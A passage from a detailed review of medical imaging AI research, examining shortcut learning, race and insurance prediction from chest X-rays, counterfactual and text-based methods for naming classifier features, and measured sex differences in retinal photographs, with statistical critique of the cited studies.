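Lotter also addressed unequal underdiagnosis, in which disease-detecting networks wrongly labelled ill patients as healthy more often in some racial groups than in others. These networks give each image a score, and developers normally use one threshold for all images to turn scores into decisions.

A single threshold can produce a gap between groups even if the network treats them identically within each view. Let m_AP and m_PA be the shares of ill patients that the network misses in the two views, and let a₁ and a₂ be the shares of ill patients in each group who had an AP view. The difference in underdiagnosis is then

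(a₁ − a₂)(m_AP − m_PA).

Suppose the network misses 10% of ill patients in AP images and 30% in PA images, perhaps because it has learned that AP patients tend to be sicker. If 70% of ill White patients and 50% of ill Black patients had AP views, it would miss 16% of ill White patients and 20% of ill Black patients.

Choosing a separate threshold for each view can make m_AP and m_PA equal, which makes the second bracket zero. The method is easy for a hospital to adopt because it doesn't require knowing a patient's race. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues, 2026) reports that view-specific thresholds reduced the racial gap in Lotter's study. But in the paper's own tests of 117 models, 102 still showed significant racial differences in false alarms with both hospital and view held constant.

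The smaller gap does not show where race prediction comes from. In the example, the disease network never uses race, and its errors differ between the groups only because the groups have different mixes of views. That difference would also give a race-predicting network a weak clue, so it can contribute to both the error gap and race prediction.

### Beer, beans and knee X-rays

Another way to test for shortcuts is to train a network to predict something that should leave no mark on the body part in the image. Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) did this in *The risk of shortcutting in deep learning algorithms for medical imaging research*. They used knee X-rays from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, an American arthritis study (more than 25,000 images, according to Medical Economics, 2024). They trained ResNet18, a small standard network, to predict which people avoided refried beans and which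 avoided beer. Medical Independent (2025) gives the AUCs as 0.63 for beans and 0.73 for beer.

One likely clue is where an X-ray was taken. In an earlier conference paper, *Algorithmic shortcutting in medical image analysis*, Koback, Hill and colleagues (2024) predicted with over 95% accuracy which clinical centre had taken a knee X-ray. Patients and their outcomes also differed between centres. If diets differed too, a network could improve its predictions of who drinks beer by recognising the centre. Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer* reports that the network could also learn the year in which an X-ray was taken. Attempts to remove such clues had little success, because when one was removed, the network learned another that it had not used before.

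This substitution is also a problem for the tests of race prediction. When Burns and colleagues fixed the tube voltage, the newly trained network could have used other clues in place of any that voltage had provided.

The knee results show that an AUC of 0.73 can arise even if the trait has no effect on the body part. If the target had been future knee pain, the same AUC could have been mistaken for a discovery. Heatmaps might not have exposed the error. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* describes the heatmaps for the bean prediction as spurious.

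Avoiding beer has no plausible direct effect on a knee X-ray, but the network may still have taken some of its clues from anatomy rather than the equipment. A knee X-ray shows the size of the bones, which differs between men and women on average. If women made up 60% of the people who avoided beer and 40% of the rest, a network that recognised only sex would predict avoidance with an AUC of 0.60. Age and weight could help in the same way. Gerrits and colleagues' retinal network had predicted testosterone by recognising sex, and part of the result for beer could have a similar origin.

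### Insurance type from normal chest X-rays

Health insurance is a more useful comparison for race because it affects where and how Americans receive care, and researchers can test it in the same chest X-ray collections. Jabbour and colleagues had already predicted insurance from MIMIC-CXR, but age alone predicted it equally well. Americans generally become eligible for Medicare, a public insurance programme, at 65. The heatmaps highlighted joints and the edges of bones, which also suggested that the model was relying on age.

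In *Algorithms Trained on Normal Chest X-rays Can Predict Health Insurance Types* (2025), Chen, Abulibdeh and colleagues therefore excluded everyone aged 65 or over. They used only frontal images labelled "no finding" that showed no tubes or other devices, which left 36,255 images from MIMIC-CXR and 6,261 from CheXpert. They trained networks to distinguish patients with private insurance from those with Medicare or Medicaid. The best design reached an AUC of 0.70 in MIMIC-CXR and 0.68 in CheXpert. When the researchers assigned the insurance labels at random, the AUC fell to about 0.5, which is chance level.

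Age, race and sex explain only part of this result. The best of five models given these traits but not the image had an AUC of 0.59, which under the normal model corresponds to about a fifth of the squared distance that the image network achieved. When the study was limited to White patients, the AUC hardly changed in MIMIC-CXR (0.695) but fell to 0.65 in CheXpert, where only about 2,500 training images remained.

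Chen and colleagues also divided the images into nine squares, as Gichoya and colleagues had done for race. With any one square removed, the AUC was 0.65 to 0.67, compared with 0.67 for the same design on the whole image. With only one square, it was 0.59 to 0.64, and the upper and middle squares gave better results than the lower ones. These results resemble those for race and are just as ambiguous.

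The researchers think that at least some of the signal comes from the body, shaped by nutrition, stress and illness. They argue that MIMIC-CXR comes from one site and still gave the strongest result, so differences between institutions cannot be the whole cause. This is correct, but it does not rule out differences within a hospital. Zech and colleagues found that units in the same hospital can use different machines, and Chen and colleagues included both AP and PA views without testing them separately. If publicly insured patients more often had an X-ray in bed, the view would give the network a clue to their insurance. The researchers acknowledge that differences in positioning, exposure or calibration could contribute.

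Some alternative explanations are anatomical. Chen and colleagues sorted ages into three bands, the last covering 50 to 64, but an image can reveal age more precisely than that. People under 65 generally qualify for Medicare through long-term disability or kidney failure, so the publicly insured group includes people with serious chronic illness. Their bodies may differ from those of privately insured people even when their images are labeled "no finding", since radiologists do not usually list weight or muscle loss as a finding.

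### How much acquisition can explain

If race affected the image only through insurance, for instance because insurance determined which clinic and machine a patient went to, no network could predict race from the image better than insurance type does. In Chen and colleagues' MIMIC-CXR training data, 43.5% of White patients' images and 27.1% of Black patients' images came from people with private insurance, so knowing the insurance type would separate the groups with an AUC of only 0.58. In CheXpert, the shares were 57.8% and 24.6%, which gives an AUC of 0.67.

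Race could still affect image acquisition through neighbourhood, referral or the way staff treat patients. But insurance is closely tied to access to care, and networks predict it with an AUC of only about 0.70 from images in which acquisition differences remain. If where and how patients receive care strongly affected these X-rays, insurance should be easier to predict. Such effects therefore seem unlikely to raise the AUC for race to 0.98.

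A clue can also help a network without being essential, as *Not So Black and White* (Bachina, Garin and colleagues, 2023) showed with sex and age. Bachina and colleagues trained a network on CheXpert to separate White from non-White patients, then tested it on MIMIC-CXR images with different mixtures of the sexes. The AUC was about 0.93 when all the White patients were men and all the others women, and about 0.87 when the sexes were reversed. Reversing a similar split at age 40 lowered it from 0.93 to 0.85. They conclude that race prediction may come mainly from such confounders. Their results support a weaker conclusion, because the network still separated the groups well when sex or age was misleading.

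Acquisition probably explains some of race prediction from chest X-rays, but not most of it. Lotter's results are good evidence that it contributes, and *RadDiff* goes further by attributing the predictions to acquisition rather than anatomy. But networks kept about four fifths of the separation between groups at a new hospital, and prediction reached an AUC of 0.99 on a single model of machine with voltage and exposure fixed. Both results are hard to reconcile with a mainly local effect. Grey levels alone hold little of the information, and networks still do well after equalisation removes overall differences in brightness and contrast.

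The strongest remaining version of the acquisition explanation is that hospitals share practices that vary by patient group, such as how they position patients. Wang and colleagues' results with distorted images fit this explanation, but they fit differences in chest shape equally well.

Researchers could better test whether race scores mainly reflect image acquisition or anatomy by comparing AP and PA X-rays taken of the same patient within a few days. The patient's bones and build would be almost the same in both images, while the machine, posture and geometry would differ. The scores should change substantially between the two images if they mainly reflect acquisition, and stay close together if they mainly reflect anatomy.

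## Altered images and written descriptions used to name the features, from 2023

Most tests of race prediction have started with a possible explanation, such as body mass index or tube voltage. These tests can rule out that explanation, but they can't identify a feature that nobody thought to record. Heatmaps don't require a list of possible explanations, but they show where a feature is without identifying it.

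Counterfactual images are an attempt to fill this gap. Researchers generate a copy of a real image, altered so that the classifier's prediction changes, and compare the two. If making the ribs slightly paler raises the predicted probability that a patient is Black, a radiologist can see and describe the difference. Researchers therefore don't need to guess the feature in advance, as long as someone can recognise it when comparing the images.

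*Exploring Healthy Retinal Aging with Deep Learning* (Menten, Holland and colleagues, 2023) describes an early example from 2020 involving diabetic macular oedema, a swelling at the centre of the retina. The generated images linked the disease to deposits that doctors already look for and to a darker fovea, which doctors do not use as a sign.

### How StylEx finds an attribute

Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues (2023), in *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, applied a method called StylEx to eight prediction tasks at Google. Atad, Dmytrenko and colleagues (2022), in *CheXplaining in Style*, had already used it to explain diagnoses from chest X-rays, and radiologists judged the results.

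Lang and colleagues began with ordinary classifiers. The one for race, trained on MIMIC-CXR images, separated Black patients from all others with an AUC of 0.96. For sex, they retrained Google's earlier retinal network on UK Biobank photographs and reached an AUC of 0.94. They wanted an AUC of roughly 0.8 or more, because there is little point in explaining a classifier that has learned little. Four of the eight classifiers fell short of that.

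They then trained an image generator. An encoder compresses each image into a list of numbers, and the generator redraws the image from the list. Another network, the discriminator, learns to tell redrawn images from real ones, which pushes the generator towards realism. A generator trained only in this way could omit faint details that matter to the classifier, because the picture would look much the same without them. The researchers therefore trained it to reduce the sum

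L_adv + 0.1 · L_rec + 0.1 · L_cls,

where L_adv penalises unrealistic images and L_rec penalises differences from the original. L_cls penalises any change in the classifier's output between the original and the redrawn copy. This last term forces the generator to keep whatever the classifier uses.

The generator has 5,952 numerical settings that control the picture. The researchers discarded 2,048 that tended to cause coarse, unrealistic changes. They turned each remaining setting up and down by four standard deviations in 1,000 images and recorded the effect on the classifier. They kept a setting if it moved the predicted probability by more than 0.15 in about 10% of the images in both groups, or 20% in one group, and the direction was consistent. They tuned these percentages by hand so that about ten settings, which they call attributes, remained for each classifier.

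The standard is easy to meet, since an attribute can meet it even if it barely affects the prediction for most images. The changes are also extreme. If a setting follows a normal curve, only about one image in 30,000 lies at least four standard deviations above the average. Exaggerating an attribute makes it easier to see, but the real difference between two groups of patients may be far smaller.

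Finally, a panel of clinicians, engineers and social scientists watched animations of each attribute, five examples at a time. A clinician described what changed, and the panel then discussed why it might help the classifier. One expert from each field had chosen the attributes beforehand, partly because the changes were easy to see and physiologically plausible. This saved time but made discovery less likely, because a real but unfamiliar feature may look implausible. The researchers also acknowledge that experts could not describe some attributes.

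### Known signs and eyeliner

Several tasks served as positive controls, because doctors already know signs that the method ought to find. The table lists the main attributes.

| Image | Prediction | AUC | Change that raised the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front of the eye | Cataract | 0.87 | Spokes of clouding in the lens, dimmer red reflection from the retina |
| Front of the eye | Low haemoglobin | 0.79 | Fainter vessels over the white of the eye, thicker eyeliner |
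| Front of the eye | High HbA1c | 0.70 | Paler eyelid margin, thinner pale ring around the cornea |
| Retina | Smoking | 0.71 | Wider veins |
| Retina | High systolic blood pressure | 0.78 | Narrower arteries |
| Retina | Male sex | 0.94 | More visible vessels in the choroid |
| Chest X-ray | Any abnormality | 0.97 | Larger left ventricle, wider mediastinum, darker image |
| Chest X-ray | Black race | 0.96 | More conspicuous bones, lower collarbones, smaller upper lungs |

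The cataract spokes, narrow arteries and enlarged heart are signs doctors would expect. The darker X-ray is probably a confound from how the images were taken. The panel linked it to portable AP images, whose exposure varies more. The paper's abstract attributes the effect to underexposure, but its results describe overexposed, darker images.

The eyeliner attribute came from photographs of diabetic patients in Los Angeles. Thicker, denser eyeliner raised the predicted probability of low haemoglobin. The same classifier also predicted sex and age, and such eyeliner raised the predicted probability that the patient was female. Low haemoglobin is common in women of reproductive age, so the classifier had probably learned to use make-up as a sign of sex.

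The eyeliner result shows that makeup can act as a shortcut, but it comes from a different kind of photograph, so it doesn't support the mascara explanation for sex prediction from the retina. Few people would have listed eyeliner as a possible shortcut in a test for anaemia. Linking it to sex, however, depended on choosing in advance which attributes to check, because the additional outputs covered only sex and age. The race classifier had no output for AP or PA view, although the view became one of the features the panel most suspected.

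The pale ring around the cornea shows why the panel needed to know how the dataset was made. The ring and high HbA1c both become more common with age, yet a thicker ring lowered the predicted probability of high HbA1c. Researchers familiar with the screening programme pointed out that it referred its sickest patients elsewhere, so the older patients who remained were relatively healthy. Plots of the data supported this explanation.

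### Three attributes for race

More visible ribs, shoulder blades, upper arm bones and vertebrae raised the predicted probability that a patient was Black. The panel's first explanation was higher average bone density, but the panel declined to call the difference biological in origin because nutrition, environment and other unmeasured factors could contribute.

Acquisition could contribute too, since a lower tube voltage would also make bones stand out more. But networks still predicted race when Burns and colleagues fixed the voltage and when Gichoya and colleagues clipped the brightest pixels. Bone may be one of several clues, and neither bone density nor voltage seems necessary.

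Larger upper lungs lowered the predicted probability that a patient was Black. Large lungs can be a sign of chronic obstructive lung disease. Some studies find less of this disease among Black people, while others find that doctors screen them for it less often. The panel called the attribute a likely confounder and said there are no known racial differences in lung volume. They probably meant inherited differences, since they attribute the variation to behaviour and environment and cite a study of racial differences in lung function.

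Higher collarbones, relative to the tops of the lungs, also lowered the predicted probability that a patient was Black, which the panel found harder to explain. Collarbones usually appear higher in AP images taken at the bedside, and the panel had expected Black patients to have more of these because Black Americans are hospitalised more often. In that case, higher collarbones would have raised the probability. In this dataset, however, AP views made up 68.9% of Black patients' images and 75.1% of everyone else's, so the result fits the data.

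The view still explains very little of the prediction. With those percentages, knowing only whether an image was AP or PA would identify Black patients with an AUC of

½ + (0.751 − 0.689)/2 = 0.53,

compared with the classifier's 0.96. Collarbone height may also carry information about posture within each view. The panel considered a curved upper spine, which lowers the collarbones and often accompanies weak bones. But weak bones are less strongly associated with Black patients, so this explanation predicts the wrong direction.

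Lang and colleagues' results make bone, lung and posture, a mix of anatomy and image acquisition, reasonable candidates for the features models use to predict race. To learn how much the three matter together, researchers would have to measure them in real X-rays and predict race from the measurements alone. Lang and colleagues left such tests to later work.

### Generated differences between male and female retinas

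For sex, StylEx highlighted the choroid, behind the retina. Making its vessels more visible raised the predicted probability that the eye was male. Lang and colleagues write that this is the opposite of what earlier research suggested. But the studies they cite measured the choroid's thickness, and pigment in front of the vessels can also affect how visible they are. The panel suggested that short sight or pigmentation might differ between the men and women in UK Biobank.

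Elsewhere the paper presents the same attribute, described as more pigment in female eyes, as further evidence of sex differences in the choroid. The attribute cannot both contradict and support the earlier findings in any simple way. Only measurements from real photographs can settle such questions, and other researchers have since made them for several proposed features. Munk and colleagues' heatmaps of OCT scans had also highlighted the choroid, but the BagNet and the covering tests on photographs pointed to the optic disc and macula.

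Menten and colleagues trained a generator on 46,444 UK Biobank OCT scans to redraw an eye at a chosen age or as the opposite sex while keeping the person's identity. They did not set out to explain an existing classifier. When the generator redrew female eyes as male, the pit at the fovea consistently became slightly deeper and steeper. In many cases the macula also became thicker overall.

Five ophthalmologists correctly sorted real from generated scans 76.6% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Two of them scored 98% and 94%, partly by looking at the choroid and the gel in front of the retina. All five found the retinal layers highly realistic. A separate network identified the intended sex in 79.7% of generated scans, almost the same as its accuracy on real ones (79.5%). This confirms that the generated scans contain information about sex, but because both networks learned from the same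 cohort, it does not confirm that the foveal pit supplies that information or that the features are free of shortcuts.

Menten and colleagues found a thicker nerve fibre layer in men, whereas an earlier study of the same cohort had found a thinner one. The generator probably did not cause the discrepancy, since it reproduced the sex difference that the team measured in real scans. The two studies used different software to outline the layers, and Menten and colleagues measured single slices rather than whole volumes, so even a difference that people can name and measure may depend on how it is measured.

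### Diffusion models and the test of realism

Ilanchezian, Boreiko and colleagues (2023) used a different kind of generator, a diffusion model, in *Generating Realistic Counterfactuals for Retinal Fundus and OCT Images using Diffusion Models*. They studied diabetic retinopathy and other eye diseases, not race, sex or age, but their results show how much such images can prove.

A diffusion model learns to remove noise. During training, software adds random noise to photographs in 1,000 steps until no picture remains, and a network learns to reverse each step. To make a counterfactual, the researchers add half of the noise to a real photograph and let the network remove it. At each step they push the result in the direction

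λ_c · g_class − λ_d · g_distance,

where g_class is the direction that most increases the predicted probability of the target class and g_distance leads away from the original photograph. The first term adds or removes signs of disease. The second keeps the vessels and optic disc in place, and λ_c and λ_d set the strength of each.

An ordinary classifier is a poor guide for this process because pixel changes too small to see can change its output. The team therefore trained a second, robust classifier to resist such changes. Guiding the process with the robust classifier produced visible lesions, but that classifier was less accurate, averaging 74% across healthy and diseased photographs against 81% for the ordinary one. The team combined the two by changing the image in the robust classifier's direction, adjusted to stay within 30 degrees of the ordinary classifier's. The altered images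 therefore partly reflect what the robust classifier has learned. If a sex classifier depended on very faint texture, this procedure might replace the texture with something easier to see.

The researchers tested how realistic the generated images looked with six ophthalmologists and four AI researchers. In each trial, participants saw two real photographs and one generated image for up to 20 seconds and had to pick out the generated one. They were right in 36.3% of trials (confidence interval 31.7% to 41.1%), little or no better than guessing (33%). With images from an older method, the ophthalmologists were right 90.4% of the time.

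The journal version by Ilanchezian, Boreiko and colleagues (2025), *Development and validation of an AI algorithm*, added a test of whether the changes made medical sense. Five ophthalmologists graded 20 real and 20 generated photographs for diabetic retinopathy. They graded 81% of the real images and 78% of the generated ones correctly. The similarity is encouraging, but the team had chosen only generated images that most participants in the first test had taken for real. The sample was also too small to rule out a moderate difference.

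No equivalent test exists for sex or race, because doctors cannot grade a photograph for either. They can confirm that a generated retinal image looks real, but a realistic image may still show the wrong feature.

The choice of λ_d causes a related problem. At 0.7, 27% of diseased photographs failed to change to "healthy". At 0.3 only 6% failed, and at 0.2 the lesions disappeared but the vessels changed too. The team chose 0.5 by looking at the results, and described this in the preprint as "frankly a qualitative judgment". A doctor can tell the removal of a diabetic retinopathy lesion from an unnecessary change to a vessel, but vessels may be part of the signal for sex, so nobody would know which changes were unnecessary there.

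### Differences described in words

*RadDiff*, published in January 2026, uses written descriptions instead of generated images. It takes two groups of chest X-rays and produces a list of findings that are more common in one group than the other. The system has two main parts, a proposer and a ranker.

The proposer draws 20 random images from each group. CheXagent, a model trained on chest X-rays and their reports, writes a caption for each image, and a general language model receives the captions and images and suggests differences. The ranker then checks each suggestion against the full groups. It uses a model that places images and text in the same numerical space, so that an image lies close to a phrase that fits it. The score for a suggestion c is

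s_c = average match of c with group A − average match of c with group B.

The system sends the best suggestions back to the proposer to refine. It also crops the images to the parts where the differences should be visible and repeats the process.

The developers tested RadDiff on 57 pairs of image groups from MIMIC-CXR with known differences, such as normal versus enlarged hearts. Its top suggestions scored 47% of the available points, counting a partial match as half a point. The general-purpose system it builds on scored 2%. RadDiff scored 61% on pairs that radiologists had rated easy and 23% on those rated hard.

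To study race, the developers trained a classifier on 15,000 X-rays, split equally among White, Asian and Black patients. Its accuracy was about 75%. They then kept only the images that the classifier assigned to White or Asian patients with a probability above 0.95 and ran RadDiff on the two groups.

The descriptions of the White group included implanted ports for delivering drugs, breathing tubes, fluid around the lungs, overinflated lungs and large hiatal hernias (part of the stomach pushed up into the chest). For the Asian group, seven of the top ten descriptions stressed normal findings, such as well-expanded lungs. A similar pattern appears in an appendix comparing White and Black patients. The developers conclude that race prediction depends largely on non-biological confounders.

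### Whether RadDiff's conclusion holds

The lists do not support a simple contrast between devices and anatomy. Ports and tubes are traces of treatment, while hernias, overinflated lungs and fluid are features of the patient's body and so count as anatomical signal, whatever caused them. Overinflated lungs also appear among the differences between White and Black patients, which agrees with the upper lung attribute that Lang and colleagues found by another method. None of the descriptions mentions exposure, contrast or the AP view, so RadDiff provides no direct evidence that image acquisition has an effect.

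Age could produce much of the pattern. The developers matched patients by age and sex when they compared pneumonia patients who died with those who survived, but the race images came from an unstratified set. When RadDiff compared older and younger COVID-19 patients in another experiment, it found overinflated lungs and flattened diaphragms in the older group and more normal contours in the younger one. If the X-rays confidently assigned to White patients came from older people, RadDiff would list similar differences.

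The classifier was also weaker than those that made race prediction famous. If the three groups were equally far apart, an accuracy of 75% would correspond to an AUC of about 0.92 between any two of them. Under the normal model, the squared distance between groups would then be roughly half that for an AUC of 0.98. The clues this classifier missed may differ from those it used. Keeping only its most confident predictions limits the evidence further, because conspicuous objects may be common in those images and rare in the rest.

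Gichoya and colleagues' network also predicted race well from images labelled "no finding", which are very unlikely to show large hernias or fluid around the lungs, so such findings are not essential either.

RadDiff can also report only what its language models can express. CheXagent was trained on reports in which radiologists describe disease and devices but do not normally record the width of the ribcage or the balance of greys. One of RadDiff's prompts specifies precise medical terms and includes the instruction to "eliminate false positives or artifacts", which could remove an acquisition confound from the answer. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* describes the racial information in chest X-rays as diffuse and not tied to one location, so a system that lists separate findings is poorly suited to describing it.

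The lists are also noisy. They show small amounts of fluid around both lungs as more common in the White group and, lower down, as more common in the Asian group. Some errors are likely, since RadDiff's top suggestion scored only 23% on hard pairs and radiologists cannot see race in an X-ray.

The developers also interpret the normal descriptions of Asian patients as underdiagnosis, and compare this to the bias Lotter studied. But their classifier predicts race and makes no diagnosis. The Asian patients may have been healthier or younger, or CheXagent may have missed their diseases. Only comparing the descriptions with the correct diagnoses could show which explanation is right.

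*Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* (2026) tries to describe features inside a network rather than differences between groups. The method rewrites a model's internal representation so that a few features capture most of an image's content. A vision-language model then describes each feature, and another language model tests the description by trying to pick it out from five candidates. The method doesn't need two groups of patients, but the descriptions still depend on what a language model can put into words.

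### From a named feature to a cause

Generated images provide stronger evidence about a classifier than descriptions of groups do. When Lang and colleagues changed an attribute, the classifier's output changed, so the classifier must use something that was altered. RadDiff only compares images that the classifier has already sorted. A hernia could be common in one group because the classifier uses it, or because it often accompanies age or something else that the classifier uses.

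People still have to interpret a generated image to name the feature. One setting may brighten the ribs and also alter the fine texture of the whole picture, and the panel would naturally notice the ribs. Researchers could test the panel's interpretation by changing the ribs alone, or by measuring bone contrast in real X-rays and checking whether it predicts the classifier's output.

Naming a feature correctly would not establish the cause. Lang and colleagues state that StylEx was not designed to assess causes. The haemoglobin classifier, for example, responds to eyeliner, although eyeliner does not lower haemoglobin. Similarly, a classifier may respond to bone contrast whether the contrast comes from inheritance, diet or tube voltage.

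Generators also learn the correlations in their training data. *AI Alignment in Medical Imaging* (2025) describes a diffusion model that redraws a chest X-ray with a different self-reported race. The method relies on software being able to separate the parts of an image that depend on race from those that do not. If a generator is trained on a dataset where White patients have more AP images, using it to change only race may also raise the collarbones. The result could look realistic while mixing a difference between patients with a difference in how staff took their X-rays.

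## Sex differences measured in the retina, 2020 to 2026

Eye doctors in Japan began measuring sex differences in real fundus photographs three years before Lang and colleagues published their generated retinas. Yamashita, Asaoka and colleagues (2020) asked how well one could tell the sexes apart using only features that doctors already knew how to measure. *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans* prompted a letter of the same title by Dieck and colleagues.

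### Thirty-nine measurements of the same eyes

The team photographed the right eyes of 76 men and 36 women, healthy volunteers with a mean age of 26, and took 39 measurements from each picture. Seven describe shape and position, such as how oval the optic disc is and the angles at which the main vessels leave it. The other 32 describe colour in eight small circles around the disc. For each circle the team recorded the average red, green and blue, and a tessellation index:

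TFI = R / (R + G + B).

The index is high when the fundus looks red, which usually means that the large vessels of the choroid show through the retina.

Men and women differed on 25 of the 39 measurements (p < 0.05). Women's retinas were greener and bluer around the disc, and men's had a higher tessellation index. Men also had rounder discs, and their upper vessels on the temple side left the disc at wider angles (64° versus 58° for the artery).

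The team combined the measurements in a formula and tested it on each volunteer after fitting it to the other 111. The formula reached an AUC of 0.779, which the article and later papers misreport as an accuracy of 77.9%. Under the normal model, that AUC corresponds to about 71% accuracy with equal numbers of men and women. Calling every volunteer male would have been right 68% of the time.

*Artificial intelligence as a gateway to scientific discovery* objects that the team ran about 40 tests on one dataset without correcting for the number of tests. If the sexes did not differ, about two of the 39 tests would have passed the significance threshold by chance. A strict correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which lowers it to 0.0013. Ten of the colour measurements still pass, but none of the shape measurements do, so the objection is fair for the vessel angles and the disc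 but much weaker for colour.

Colour accounted for about 85% of the gap between men's and women's scores on the formula, calculated by multiplying each published weight by the average difference between the sexes in that measurement. The amount of blue on the temple side of the optic disc differed between the sexes by 0.95 standard deviations, enough for an AUC of 0.75 on its own.

A much larger sample later supported the shape differences too. Yamashita, Asaoka and colleagues (2024) studied 1,653 residents of the island of Kumejima aged 40 or over in *Relationship between fundus sex index obtained using color fundus parameters*. Using 42 measurements, including the colour of the fovea, they distinguished women from men with an AUC of 0.804. Women's optic discs were again more oval, their retinas greener and their vessels closer to the fovea.

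### When the differences appear

In *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters* (2023), Yamashita, Asaoka and colleagues photographed the retinas of 53 boys and 56 girls at a Japanese primary school once a year to find out when sex differences appear. They took 54 measurements from each picture and fitted a separate formula for each age.

| Mean age | AUC for sex |
|---|---|
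| 8.5 | 0.563 |
| 9.5 | 0.461 |
| 10.5 | 0.655 |
| 11.5 | 0.731 |

The team links the rise to puberty, which starts around age 10. The last two increases were statistically significant, so the formula probably became better at distinguishing boys from girls. Puberty is only one possible reason, because the eyeball also lengthens during these years.

The team suggests that the dip at 9.5 might come from adult sex differences briefly cancelling out childhood ones. Chance is a simpler explanation, since with about 55 children of each sex, an AUC near 0.5 has a margin of error of about ±0.11. Testing each child on a formula fitted to the others also pushes the AUC slightly below 0.5 when there is no signal, because leaving out a boy raises the share of girls in the remaining group.

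The individual features are less certain than the overall trend. Five of the 54 measurements differed significantly at age 11.5, but two or three would be expected to do so by chance, and the team did not correct for multiple comparisons. An earlier analysis of 119 eight-year-olds from the same project had found more oval discs in girls, but the follow-up did not.

### Hypotheses suggested by a network

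Yamashita and colleagues chose their measurements from medical knowledge, so a network might rely on something quite different. Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues tried to start from the network instead in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method* (2023). This paper is the journal version of the preprint that criticised the uncorrected tests.

Researchers trained a network on 3,306 photographs of healthy eyes. It predicted sex with an AUC of 0.728 on other patients from a hospital in Vancouver and 0.658 on a public collection from many hospitals. They then made heatmaps and used software to alter photographs step by step to raise the network's score for "male" or "female". The software added thick, vessel-like tubes and a sharper optic disc to the male versions, and made the disc fainter in the female versions.

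These pictures are hard to interpret, so the researchers used them only as a source of ideas. They wrote down 14 specific hypotheses, such as that men have more vessel branches, and tested all of them on 100 new photographs. They then retested those that passed on 400 more. The table gives the size of each difference in standard deviations (d) in both rounds, and the fourth column gives the published p-values from the second round.

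| Measurement | d, 100 images | d, 400 images | Adjusted p, as published | Adjusted p, two-sided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nodes where vessels meet or end | 0.98 | 0.30 | 0.014 | 0.027 |
| Vessel branches | 1.07 | 0.27 | 0.016 | 0.031 |
| Darkness around the disc | 0.35 | 0.24 | 0.023 | 0.047 |
| Total vessel length | 0.79 | 0.21 | 0.045 | 0.090 |
| Vessel coverage, upper temple side | 0.61 | 0.19 | 0.048 | 0.097 |
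| Disc area | 0.71 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.35 |
| Vessel coverage, lower temple side | 0.51 | 0.05, reversed | 0.40 | 0.81 |
| Vessel coverage, whole picture | 0.59 | 0.01 | 0.42 | 0.83 |
| Radius of the vessel-free zone at the fovea | 0.55 | 0.02, reversed | 0.42 | 0.83 |

Five differences passed both rounds, and all five measurements were larger in men. The average d fell from 0.69 in the first round to about 0.15 in the second. A fall should be expected, because with 50 images of each sex, a difference had to reach about 0.33 to pass the first test, so a true difference of 0.25 could pass only if chance had exaggerated it. A study that had stopped after the first round would have reported large effects that do not exist.

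Ten measurements in the first round had p-values below 0.05, although the number given in the text is nine. The tenth, vessel coverage of the macula, does not appear in the second round's results.

### Whether the five differences hold up

The researchers corrected for multiple tests with the Benjamini–Hochberg method. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and multiplies each by the number of tests divided by its rank:

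adjusted p = p × 9 / rank.

For vessel nodes, d is 0.299 with 200 images of each sex, so the test statistic is 0.299 × √(200/2), or 2.99. A two-sided test, which counts a difference in either direction, gives p = 0.003, or 0.027 after adjustment. The published value is half that, and the other four published values are also half their two-sided equivalents, so the researchers must have used one-sided tests, though they describe them only as two-sample t-tests.

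One-sided tests are defensible because the researchers predicted the direction of each difference beforehand. But the differences in vessel length and vessel coverage are significant only with one-sided tests. Three other differences remain significant with two-sided tests.

The tests for all five measurements also treated every image as independent, but the 400 images came from only 297 people. About 100 people contributed both eyes, and a person's two eyes resemble each other. If the correlation between them is 0.7, which is a guess, the test statistics shrink by about 14%. Nodes and branches would then be barely significant in a one-sided test (p of about 0.046), and darkness around the disc would narrowly miss significance. Nodes and branches are also nearly the same measurement, since a vessel tree with more branches has more junctions.

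Some healthy eyes have a harmless crescent of pigment or a patch of thinned tissue beside the disc. In the preprint, excluding all images with these variations reduced d for darkness from 0.24 to 0.20 and raised the p-value to 0.053. Among the 36 images with a pigmented crescent, d was 0.91. Crescents may therefore contribute to the difference in darkness, but they don't seem to explain all of it.

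The preprint does not establish that the network uses these differences, although it states this on the grounds that the network alone inspired the hypotheses. People looked at altered pictures, turned their impressions into measurements and confirmed that some of these measurements differ between men and women. To show that the network uses vessel branches, they would also have had to check whether its score changes with the number of branches. The network was trained partly on images from patients with a mean age of 82, while the people in the two test rounds averaged 43, so some hypotheses may have failed because they hold only in old eyes.

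### Colour, eye length and the choroid

The studies agree best on colour. Yamashita and colleagues found greener, bluer retinas in women, and Delavari and colleagues found a darker area around the disc in men. These findings fit together because a photograph with less green and blue looks darker when software converts it to grey. A redder fundus in men also fits the StylEx result, in which more visible choroidal vessels raised the predicted probability that an eye was male. Lang and colleagues thought this result contradicted earlier research, but Yamashita and colleagues had reported a difference in the same direction and attributed it to men's thinner choroid, which shows its large vessels more clearly.

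Three groups, in Japan, Canada and Britain, used different methods and found compatible sex differences. This is the best evidence so far that networks could be reading sex from a real feature of the eye. Dieck and colleagues found no colour difference, but their image processing evens out colour.

A difference in exposure is unlikely to explain the Japanese result. A brighter exposure would normally raise the values for all three colors, but on the nasal side of the disc, women's values were 14% higher for blue, 6% higher for green and less than 1% higher for red. Lens yellowing is also an unlikely explanation, because the volunteers were under 40 and few of them would have had it.

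The colour difference might explain why more vessel branches were counted in men, though nobody has tested this. Delavari and colleagues traced the vessels with a neural network, and Coyner and colleagues suspected that such software can confuse retinal vessels with those of the choroid. If choroidal vessels are easier to see in men, the software could trace some of them and count them as extra retinal branches.

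The preprint suggests instead that male retinas need more oxygen. For *Effects of age, sex, and axial length on macular structure and perfusion*, Ito, Endo and colleagues (2026) scanned one eye of each of 297 Japanese patients. They found no sex difference in perfusion density, the share of the macula that small blood vessels fill. This result does not support the preprint's idea, but the scans covered only the central six millimetres, so they do not rule out a difference in the larger vessels farther out.

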